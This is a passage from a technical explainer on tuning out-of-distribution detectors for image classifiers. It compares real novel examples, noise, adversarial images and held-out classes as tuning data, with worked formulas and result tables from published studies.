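Testing on fresh examples of the expected kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the detector would catch 91% of those too. Whether tuning helps depends on which novel inputs the detector receives in use. If a share $q$ of them raise $x_1$ and the rest raise $x_2$, the detector tuned on raised $x_1$ catches $0.91q + 0.05(1-q)$ of them. This exceeds 77% only if $q$ is above about 84%.

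### Novel examples in the calibration set

Novel examples do a different kind of harm if the engineer puts them in the calibration set. A novel input has no true class, but an engineer might count every prediction on one as a mistake, hoping to make the network more cautious. In the earlier worked example, a two-class network had a lead of 4 on each of 1,000 inputs and was right on 880, so the fitted temperature was 2.01. Now add $m$ novel inputs, also with a lead of 4, and count them all as wrong. The fitted confidence and temperature become

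$$\text{confidence} = \frac{880}{1000+m}, \qquad T = \frac{4}{\ln\frac{880}{120+m}}$$

| Novel inputs added | Share of the set | Fitted $T$ | Confidence on familiar inputs (accuracy 88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.01 | 88% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.43 | 84% |
| 250 | 20% | 4.62 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 50% | No finite value | 50% |

With 250 novel inputs in the validation set, the network assigns 70% confidence to predictions on familiar inputs that are right 88% of the time. With more than 760, most predictions in the set are wrong, and the fitted temperature grows without limit. Detectors are commonly tuned on equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, but calibrating on such a set here would make the confidences useless.

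The result also depends on how common the engineer assumes novel inputs to be. If 20% of inputs in deployment really are novel, the fitted confidence of 70% matches average accuracy, but it is 18 points too low on familiar inputs and 70 points too high on novel ones. If only 1% are novel, average accuracy is 87%, so the confidence is 17 points too low on average.

Giving each novel input equal probabilities as its target, instead of counting it as wrong, reduces the effect. With 250 novel inputs, the temperature would be 2.83 and confidence on familiar inputs would be 80%, still 8 points too low. This fits the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found with texture images. A single temperature cannot lower confidence on novel inputs without also lowering it on familiar ones, so it is better to use the detector to handle novel inputs.

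### OD-test: tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers long tested detectors on the same kind of novelty they had tuned them on, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how misleading this is. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets:

1. Train the method on a source dataset, which defines what is familiar.
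2. Choose its threshold and any other free settings so that it separates held-out source images from a tuning dataset of novel images.
3. Measure how accurately it separates fresh source images from a target dataset, which played no part in the first two steps.
4. Repeat for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

They used seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs, and two kinds of random noise. They tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, in which the tuning and target images come from the same dataset, on all 46 possible pairs. Familiar and novel images counted equally, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

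A neural network trained directly to tell source images from tuning images failed most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the novel images came from a third dataset. When set to accept nearly all the familiar images, it detected only about 36% of these novel ones.

The two-dataset test generally overstated a method's accuracy more when the method had more free settings for separating familiar from novel images. ODIN, with two settings and a threshold, did best on larger and more varied images, though every method averaged only between 60% and 78% on those images. On average, a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison with the nearest training image beat both a threshold on the softmax probability and an ensemble of five networks.

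Part of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the score. OD-test requires each method to choose its threshold on the tuning dataset, whereas an engineer can set it on familiar data alone. A threshold chosen to catch obvious novelties could be too lax for subtle ones, even if the score ranks both well. But a misplaced threshold seems unlikely to explain the whole failure of the trained network, because training could change the score itself.

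Shafaei and colleagues reject adding a "none of these" class to the classifier on similar grounds. A finite sample can't capture everything the class would have to include, and a network would need to be much more complex to represent all that variety. For engineers who tune on novel images, they recommend the most varied set available and a method that is unlikely to overfit it.

### Rankings that change with the tuning set

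The choice of tuning set also affects which detector looks best. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different novel datasets from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, then compared miss rates on each test dataset for a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. For some detectors, the miss rate varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of detectors changed.

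Mondal and colleagues report that the variation was especially large for detectors with more settings. Another of their experiments gives an idea of the size. They tuned detectors for a CIFAR-100 network either on images of random noise or on familiar images with small adversarial changes, and tested them on other datasets. These are the AUROCs with handwritten digits as the novel inputs:

| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images |
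|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Activation clipping | 1 | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Piecewise linear reshaping of features | 7 | 51.8% | 76.6% |

The seven-setting detector was barely better than guessing after tuning on noise, but it outperformed activation clipping after tuning on altered images. Activation clipping has only one setting, but its performance still depended somewhat on the tuning data. The size of this effect seems to depend on how much a setting can change the order of the scores, and the number of neighbours changes that order very little.

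A published ranking of detectors therefore partly reflects how well each one suits a particular tuning set. An engineer who tunes a benchmark's top detector on different images may not get the same performance. Mondal and colleagues respond by tuning on classes held out from the training data, which avoids the need for outside images.

### Separate classes from shared collections

Benchmarks now guard against the worst of this bias. Zhang and colleagues keep the novel classes used for tuning out of the test, and they apply the same rule to novel images used in training. An earlier version of their benchmark did not, and they say this silently turned novelty detection into ordinary classification, since a network could learn the test classes in advance.

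Following the rule takes work. To find novel training images for the CIFAR benchmarks, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, which left 597. For the full ImageNet benchmark, they gave up on novel training images because it was hard to find any that did not overlap with the test data. Newer papers still use the rule for tuning. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes with separate novel classes and with 1,000 familiar images for CIFAR or 5,000 for ImageNet.

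The rule requires separate classes but not separate collections, and in all four benchmarks the novel images used for tuning come from a collection that also supplies test images.

| Familiar data | Novel tuning images | Test images from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | Other Tiny ImageNet classes, one of two near datasets |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | Part of OpenImage-O | The rest of OpenImage-O, one of three far datasets |

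Images in a collection can share traits besides their classes, such as how they were cropped, resized or compressed. Liang and colleagues' shrunk Tiny ImageNet images, which have obvious artefacts, are an extreme case. A flexible detector could learn to recognise these traits and so do well on new classes from the same collection without being any better at detecting novelty elsewhere.

### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

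Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of a detector's apparent improvement comes from recognising the dataset. They used 11 public ImageNet networks and trained six network designs on CIFAR-100. For each novel dataset, they fitted one detector on half of that dataset's images along with familiar images, and another on only the other novel datasets. They tested both detectors on the remaining half of that dataset, so the test images were identical.

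They started with a score that has no free settings and compares an input's distance from the nearest class with how much its distances from all the classes vary. They then made the fit increasingly flexible. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC when the fit had used the same dataset, and the second is the AUROC when it had not.

| What the engineer fits | ImageNet, same / new | CIFAR-100, same / new |
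|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% / 89.1% | 80.8% / 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% / 89.4% | 82.3% / 80.8% |
| Weights on 13 summary scores | 92.1% / 90.2% | 85.2% / 80.4% |
| A small network on the same 13 scores | 93.4% / 89.8% | 87.6% / 79.8% |
| Weights on every feature | 98.9% / 91.7% | 94.5% / 74.7% |

On ImageNet, weighting every feature seemed to raise the AUROC by 9.8 points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1 on a new dataset. Testing on fresh images from the same dataset would not have revealed these drops, because it only checks whether the detector has memorised individual images.

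They also tuned the single constant as the benchmark prescribes, on the one dataset set aside for tuning. The two AUROCs then differed by at most 0.02 points. Tuning on images from the same collection as some of the test images therefore seems harmless when choosing only one constant, but these experiments don't show that it is harmless when fitting more than one.

The number of fitted parameters explains little of the problem. The small network had about 140,000 parameters and the weighting of the same 13 scores had only 13, but their results on new datasets differed by less than a point. The problem depended more on whether the fit could use the identity of the class an image resembles. Lee and Kang tested this with each image's list of distances from all the classes. They fitted one detector to the list in its original order and another to the same distances sorted from smallest to largest,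 which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap between results on the same datasets and on new ones was 8.3 points for the original order and 3.1 for the sorted list. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

Suppose most of the novel images used for tuning happen to resemble trucks. A detector fitted to the original list can learn to flag anything that looks slightly like a truck, which is useless if the next novel images resemble birds. Fitting to the sorted list avoids this because the detector can learn only general patterns, such as being unusually far from every class.

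For a weighted sum of features, the size of the gap has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average familiar input to the average input of novel dataset $t$, measured in standard deviations and allowing for correlations between features. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other novel datasets. Then

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{new}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

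where $d'$ is the distance between the mean scores of familiar and novel inputs, in standard deviations of the score. In the example with two features, the shifts have length 3 and are at right angles. The detector tuned on raised $x_1$ therefore has a $d'$ of 3 on the expected kind and zero on inputs with raised $x_2$, which corresponds to AUROCs of 98% and 50%.

On the ImageNet networks, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.91 for fits that could not use class identity and 0.42 for those that could. If the shifts had length 3, as in the example, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 86% of a new kind of novelty with the first kind of fit and 35% with the second. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps, so an engineer with several novel datasets can estimate the angles before fitting anything.

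These results cover two image benchmarks and only two types of fit, a weighted sum and a small network. The formula also assumes that familiar and novel inputs vary in the same way around their averages, which is only roughly true of real data.

### Evidence that varied examples help

Training on real novel examples can nevertheless help a detector recognise other kinds of novelty. Outlier Exposure, a training method from 2018, adds a large and varied set of unrelated examples to the training data and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. In tests on text and images, this helped detectors recognise kinds of anomaly that were not in the added data.

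Zhang and colleagues tested the method with their separate classes. The table gives the AUROC for near and far novel inputs. For ordinary training, the score is the maximum softmax probability.

| Familiar data | Ordinary training, near / far | Outlier Exposure, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 88.3% / 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

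Accuracy on familiar images fell by about half a point. The images added for the CIFAR networks came from ImageNet, as did the Tiny ImageNet images in the near group. Some of the improvement on the near group could therefore come from recognising ImageNet images. This doesn't explain the improvement on the far group, which consists of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, so that improvement is good evidence that varied examples generalise.

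The benefit was much smaller for ImageNet-200, where detection of far novelties got slightly worse. A classifier trained on 200 varied classes may already have most of the features it would learn from the extra images. Variety alone is also not enough, since two other methods that trained on the same added images did worse than ordinary training at detecting near novelties for CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 77.1% and 78.0%.

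Outlier Exposure can correct a problem that tuning can't, because it changes the network's weights, whereas tuning changes only a few settings on top of a frozen network. In the earlier experiment with dogs and cats, for example, training on other animals might have taught the network features that separate dogs from cats.

### When narrow examples generalise and when they don't

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested a similar training method with only one added dataset at a time. Their "confidence loss" is

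$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{novel}}\big[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\Vert\, p(x))\big]$$

The first term is the usual NLL. The second is zero when the network gives a novel input equal probabilities for all classes (the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$), and grows as the probabilities become less equal. $\beta$ is the weight of the second term. The table gives the share of novel images detected using the maximum softmax probability at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

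| Familiar data | Novel test images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 (used in training) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | Scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | Random noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (used in training) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
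| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Two datasets gave opposite results depending on which one the classifier learned to classify. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as its novel examples also detected almost all other novel images. With the roles reversed, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected house numbers and almost nothing else, and it got worse at detecting other objects and scenes. Testing only on house numbers would have missed this failure.

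Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers did not effectively cover the other kinds of novelty. When house numbers are the novel examples, a network can simply learn to recognise digits. When CIFAR-10 images are the novel examples, it probably has to learn what is distinctive about house numbers, because CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles against many backgrounds.

They also argue that novel examples should lie close to the familiar data, and illustrate this with a simulation of two classes in a plane. They added 100 novel points, drawn either from a square with sides of 100 units or from one with sides of 40 units around the classes. With points from the large square, the network stayed overconfident just outside the familiar region. With points from the small square, it was confident only where the familiar data lay, and this held throughout the large square. A hundred points were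 enough to surround the classes closely but too few to fill the large square.

### Examples that an engineer already has

Some novel inputs may be available before a system goes into use. For example, a clinic that has tried out a skin classifier will have photographs of bandages and tattoos among its test images. In *NovelCraft* (2022), Feeney, Schneider and colleagues argue that some novelties are often available in practice, and call it "a missed opportunity" not to use them. Their dataset comes from a modified version of the video game Minecraft in which an artificial agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick.

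Like the image benchmark, their dataset uses separate classes for tuning and testing. Tuning uses five kinds of inserted object, with 332 images in which the object is clearly visible. Testing uses another 43 kinds of object and one change to the game itself. The engineer can therefore tune on known novelties and measure performance on others.

Besides helping to choose settings, novel examples let an engineer compare detectors on measures that can't be computed without them. Feeney and colleagues chose each method's settings by its AUROC on the tuning objects. On the test objects, a method called NDCC had the highest AUROC, at 74.5%, compared with 68.9% for an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. But with thresholds set to catch 95% of the novel test images, NDCC wrongly flagged 91% of the normal ones and the autoencoder 78%.

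*NovelCraft* argues for using available novelties but doesn't support this with a comparison. All the methods could use the five tuning objects, so the main results don't show how much those objects helped.

### When each argument holds

Tuning on real examples is hardest to justify when the detector is flexible, the examples are narrow and the novel inputs in use could be almost anything, as with a network trained to separate photographs of cats and dogs from house numbers. It is best justified when most novel inputs belong to a few known kinds. If filing errors send abdominal scans to a hospital's chest-scan classifier every week, a detector that catches nearly all of them is worth having, even if it does no better than before on anything else. With enough labelled examples, the engineer could even add "abdominal scan" to the classifier as an ordinary class.

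Between these extremes, an engineer with several kinds of novel example can test whether tuning generalises:

1. Group the examples by kind and by source, so that images from one camera or one collection stay together.
2. Leave out one group, choose the settings on the others, and measure the AUROC on the group left out.
3. Measure the AUROC on the same group for a score with no free settings, such as energy at a temperature of 1.
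4. Repeat for every group.

If the tuned detector is better on most of the left-out groups and not much worse on any, it has probably learned something general from the examples. Lee and Kang found that the gap between same and new datasets kept shrinking as they added more novel datasets to the fit, so ten groups of 100 images are likely to be more useful than one group of 1,000. The test has the same weakness as the tuning set, though, because it includes only kinds of novelty that somebody thought of or happened to come across.

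The engineer can also use the examples without relying on them completely. In the two-feature case, suppose the detector flags an input if $x_1$ exceeds 1.96 or if the distance from the centre exceeds 2.72. Each rule has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so their combined rate is at most 5%. The combination catches at least 85% of the novelties that raise $x_1$, compared with 91% for the tuned detector. It also catches at least 68% of those that raise $x_2$ or lower $x_1$, which the tuned detector almost always misses.

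## Tuning a detector without real novel examples

Before a system goes into use, an engineer often has no novel inputs, or only a few that seem unrepresentative. The engineer can then either use a score that needs no tuning or tune the detector on stand-ins for novel inputs. Settings tuned on stand-ins help in use only if real novel inputs differ from familiar ones in a similar way to the stand-ins.

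### Scores with no free settings

The maximum probability, the energy at a temperature of 1 and the top logit's lead over the mean logit all work without tuning. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a stronger score of this kind by changing how the network trains. Their network learns a typical feature vector for each class and measures the distance $d_k$ from an input's features to each one. During training, the probabilities are

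$$p_k = \frac{e^{-10\,d_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-10\,d_j}}$$

After training, the network drops the factor of 10. The novelty score is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose the distances to three classes are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2. With the factor, the top probability is 99.8%, so pushing the classes further apart would barely reduce the training loss. Without it, the top probability is 50%, so the score can still vary between inputs.

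For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the novel inputs, the method achieved an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary training and the maximum probability. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The method also beat ODIN tuned on adversarial images in all 18 combinations of network, familiar data and novel data.

The factor of 10 is itself a setting, which Macêdo and colleagues fixed after experiments on a house-number classifier, but larger values barely changed detection. A bigger drawback is that the engineer has to train the network this way from the start. The method also works against calibration because it is designed to make confidence as low as possible. Anyone who wants usable probabilities from such a network has to fit a temperature afterwards, probably one far below 1.

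### Misclassified familiar examples

The network's own mistakes on held-out familiar data can stand in for novel inputs. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used them to set a threshold. Their network has a second output, $c$, between 0 and 1, which estimates whether its prediction will be right. During training, a low $c$ gives the network part of the answer, at a price:

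$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p'_{\text{true}} - \lambda \log c$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lowering $c$ reduces the first term of the loss and raises the second, so it reduces the total loss only on inputs that the network would probably misclassify. The detector flags an input if $c$ is at or below the threshold.

DeVries and Taylor used real novel examples to choose the threshold with the lowest detection error, the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Without such examples, they chose the threshold that best separated correct predictions from mistakes. The table gives the detection error for CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of novel images. The first figure in each cell is for a threshold chosen using real novel images, and the second is for one chosen using mistakes.

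| Network | Maximum probability | Learned confidence $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% / 11.8% | 10.9% / 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% / 12.5% | 9.7% / 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% / 12.3% | 9.1% / 10.8% |

Tuning the detector on the network's mistakes instead of real novel images made it less than two percentage points worse. In every test, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one, so the detector raised more false alarms but missed fewer novel images.

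An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using familiar data alone. They can also use the classifier's mistakes to roughly estimate the miss rate, assuming that novel inputs score about the same as mistakes. The estimate will be too low for novel inputs that get high confidence, like the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats. It may also rest on few examples, since a classifier that is right 96% of the time makes only about 200 mistakes on 5,000 images.

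Misclassified examples are probably less useful for choosing a detector's settings than for choosing its threshold. When a network mistakes a dog for a cat, its logits for the two classes are usually close, and ODIN's high temperature helps because it gives little weight to this closeness. Tuning ODIN on misclassified examples would therefore tend to favour a low temperature.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, trained a small network to detect a classifier's mistakes. Its input was the classifier's sorted logits for an image and for five altered copies, such as a blurred one. They tested it on classifiers for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Across three classifiers and two novel datasets, the average AUROC was 79.7% for the maximum probability and 85.1% for the detector trained on mistakes. Adding images from an unrelated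 dataset to the detector's training raised its average to 89.0%, even though the test favoured training on mistakes by counting misclassified familiar images as novel.

### Random noise

Noise images are the easiest stand-in to make. The engineer draws every pixel from a normal distribution and clips it to the valid range. Sun and colleagues used such images to choose the cutoff for activation clipping. Mondal and colleagues tried standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and found that results varied considerably with the noise level, so the engineer has to choose that level too.

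Tuning on noise assumes that novel inputs look nothing like familiar ones. This suits far novelties better than near ones. VRA, one of the detectors that Mondal and colleagues tested, reshapes each feature $h$ using three settings:

$$\text{VRA}(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & h < \alpha \\ h + \gamma & \alpha \le h \le \beta \\ \beta & h > \beta \end{cases}$$

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, VRA tuned on noise had an average AUROC of 92.0% for far novelties and 67.8% for near ones. Tuning it on adversarial images instead gave 88.0% for far novelties and 76.0% for near ones.

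A detector with only one setting can still have this problem. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, nearest-neighbour distance did equally well with either tuning set. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, its AUROC for iNaturalist images was 63.8% after tuning on noise and 86.4% after tuning on adversarial images. The number of neighbours, which could range from 1 to 500 in the search, evidently mattered much more there.

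### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a familiar image with a small change that makes the network's loss $L$ larger:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned detectors on such images eight years before Mondal and colleagues adopted them as a baseline. Their own detector measures how far an input's features $f(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for the features' covariance $\Sigma$:

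$$S(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

It computes this distance, known as the Mahalanobis distance, at several layers of the network and adds the results with fitted weights. Before doing so, it changes the pixels slightly, as ODIN does. The weights and the size of the pixel change need tuning.

The table gives AUROCs for a 34-layer ResNet. The first figure in each pair is for a detector tuned on real images from the novel test dataset, and the second is for one tuned on adversarial images.

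| Familiar data | Novel images | Maximum probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.9% | 96.7% / 86.5% | 99.1% / 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.0% | 94.0% / 93.9% | 99.5% / 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.5% | 93.9% / 72.0% | 98.4% / 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 87.6% / 83.6% | 98.2% / 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 75.8% | 85.6% / 81.9% | 98.2% / 82.3% |

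Each drop comes partly from losing the unfair advantage of tuning and testing on the same dataset. But on house numbers, ODIN tuned on adversarial images did worse than the untuned maximum probability, possibly because ODIN's pixel change is the reverse of the step that creates an adversarial image. Tuning may therefore have fitted ODIN to the attack.

An adversarial image still shows a known class, so strictly it is a shifted input. Tuning a detector on adversarial images assumes that they disturb the network's features much as a new class would. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) offers some support for this assumption. For a CIFAR-100 network, the channels (groups of features) that separated adversarial images well from familiar ones were largely the same as those that worked well for four real novel datasets.

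### Synthesised outliers

An engineer can also damage or recombine familiar images more drastically. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) uses the altered images only to choose between detectors. The method splits the normal images in two, turns one half into artificial anomalies and measures how well each detector separates them from the other half. It makes the anomalies either with CutPaste, which alters a small part of an image, or by using a generative model to transfer one image's style to another. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which concerns sounds inside electric cars, notes that all such validation sets mislead if real anomalies differ greatly from the artificial ones.

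*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) compares creating outliers for medical images in pixel space and in latent space. The pixel-space outliers are badly damaged training images. The researchers either distorted an image and then shuffled 16 patches cut from it, or passed it through large random filters. The latent-space outliers are artificial feature vectors, drawn from the tails of a bell curve fitted to each class's features.

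In this study the outliers helped to train the network. An extra loss pushed the energy of familiar examples below one limit and that of outliers above another. Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on familiar validation images, so they needed no novel data. They tested on ten medical datasets with two kinds of novelty: images of another type or organ, such as a chest X-ray given to a skin classifier, and new classes of the same type, such as an unknown skin disease. These are the average AUROCs:

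| Method | Outliers | Other image types | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized ODIN | None | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| VOS | Latent | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| NDA | Pixel | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Their method | Pixel, plus latent familiar examples | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Pixel-space outliers alone worked well for other image types but poorly for new classes, possibly because shuffled patches look more like a different kind of scan than a different disease. The last method draws nearly the same points from the tails of each class as VOS does, but treats them as familiar rather than novel. On skin images, combining pixel-space outliers with these latent familiar examples gave an average AUROC of 91.8%, while using latent outliers with ordinary altered images as the familiar examples gave 61.5%. Whether to treat a point in the tail of a class as familiar or novel is therefore a guess that can greatly affect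 the results, and familiar data alone can't settle it.

### Known classes held out as if novel

The remaining substitute is real, labeled data from known classes that the engineer leaves out when training a copy of the network. Those classes are then novel to the copy.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) applies this idea by dividing the classes into groups and training one classifier per group, with that group as its novel data. With 100 classes in five groups, each classifier is trained with 80 classes as known and 20 as novel. The five classifiers together form the detector. This version still needs a small set of real novel images to decide which stage of training to keep.

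To train a detector without real novel examples, Bahat and Shakhnarovich treated some known classes as novel. They set aside two of STL-10's ten classes for the final test. For each of the 28 possible pairs among the other eight, they trained a classifier without that pair and recorded its logits on images from all eight classes. They trained one detector on the pooled logits and applied it to a classifier trained on all eight. The detector's average AUROC over ten choices of test classes was 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for the maximum probability.

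That gain is weak evidence that holding out classes helps by itself. Without the altered copies of each image, the detector reached only 71.6%. The test again counted mistakes as novel, and the classifiers were right only 57% of the time, so more than half of the images the detector was supposed to catch were probably ordinary mistakes.

Mondal and colleagues turned the idea into a general way to tune any detector with settings $\phi$:

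1. Choose $M$ classes at random and train a copy of the network on the rest.
2. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the copy's known classes and from the omitted ones.
3. Repeat the first two steps for $N$ random choices of classes.
4. Find the settings $\phi_M$ with the highest AUROC, averaged over all $N$ copies and the $S$ tuning sets drawn for each:

$$A(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}\big(\phi;\ \text{copy } i,\ \text{tuning set } j\big)$$

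5. Do this for several values of $M$. For each, draw new tuning sets from the same splits, recompute the average for $\phi_M$, and keep the $M$ with the highest result.
6. Apply the chosen settings to the original network, which knows every class.

The familiar images in the tuning sets should be ones that the copy did not train on. Otherwise, tuning may favour settings that separate memorised images from new ones.

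Averaging over splits matters because a single choice of classes could be unusually easy or hard. If $M$ is too small, the omitted classes have little variety, and if it is too large, the copies no longer resemble the original network. Mondal and colleagues tried omitting 1 to 5 classes for CIFAR-10, 5 to 40 for CIFAR-100 and 50 to 300 for ImageNet.

### How well held-out classes work

Mondal and colleagues compared the three sources of tuning data on five detectors: VRA, activation clipping, nearest-neighbour distance, ASH (which discards all but the largest features) and PLF (the piecewise linear detector with seven settings). They used the same resampling rule to choose the noise level, the strength of the adversarial change and $M$. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all the novel test datasets in each benchmark. Each cell lists the results of tuning on noise, adversarial images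 and held-out classes, in that order.

| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clipping | 1 | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 |
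| VRA | 3 | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 |

Tuning on held-out classes gave VRA and PLF their best average on all four benchmarks. Detectors with one setting gained little or nothing from it, and ASH did consistently better when tuned on adversarial images.

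Most of the large differences are between tuning on noise and tuning on other data. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs for a CIFAR-10 network, VRA scored 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on adversarial images and 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes. The last two results are hard to tell apart because their standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.6 points. Held-out classes usually beat adversarial images by one or two points for VRA and PLF, although the gap reached 6.7 points for PLF on ImageNet-200. For PLF on the ImageNet ResNet-50, held-out classes were best on only three of the five novel datasets (the paper's text says all five), and noise was 5 points better on textures.

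A harder comparison is with the benchmark's own tuning data, which are real novel images. The first figure in each cell is for those images, and the second is for held-out classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clipping | 87.1 / 87.5 | 90.4 / 91.0 | 77.4 / 77.4 | 93.7 / 92.6 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.0 | 78.5 / 80.7 | 78.2 / 78.2 | 95.7 / 95.3 |
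| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 90.5 | 93.0 / 92.8 | 71.1 / 71.5 | 90.2 / 89.9 |
| VRA | 88.9 / 87.4 | 92.1 / 91.6 | 77.8 / 75.3 | 94.9 / 91.9 |
| PLF | 89.7 / 86.8 | 92.7 / 90.6 | 76.8 / 78.1 | 95.3 / 91.9 |

On CIFAR-10, tuning on held-out classes worked better for activation clipping and ASH but worse for the other three methods, especially PLF. On ImageNet and ImageNet-200, it worked worse for far novelties in all ten comparisons, by up to 3.4 points, but slightly better for near novelties in eight of ten.

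Mondal and colleagues expected that a detector tuned on hard examples, which are close to the familiar data, would also handle far ones. The ImageNet results are evidence against this. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark's ImageNet tuning images come from the same collection as one of its far test sets.

### The costs of retraining

The method requires training many networks. Mondal and colleagues trained ten for each of five values of $M$ on CIFAR-10, 50 in all, and 80 on CIFAR-100. They report that each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, but note that the computation could be prohibitive for large language models or networks that label every pixel. An engineer can avoid most of this training by fixing $M$ in advance. On ImageNet-200, each detector's average AUROC varied by less than a point between the values of $M$.

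Fixing $M$ may also lose little because the rule for choosing it is doubtful. For ASH, nearest-neighbour distance and PLF on ImageNet-200, the rule selected 10 omitted classes, which gave the lowest or joint-lowest average on the real novel datasets. Testing on new images from the same splits shows whether the settings fit chance patterns in the first images, but not whether they suit other kinds of novelty. The rule also compares AUROCs across tasks of different difficulty, so it can favour the $M$ whose omitted classes are easiest to detect. Choosing a noise level this way has the same problem, since the most obvious noise gets the highest AUROC.

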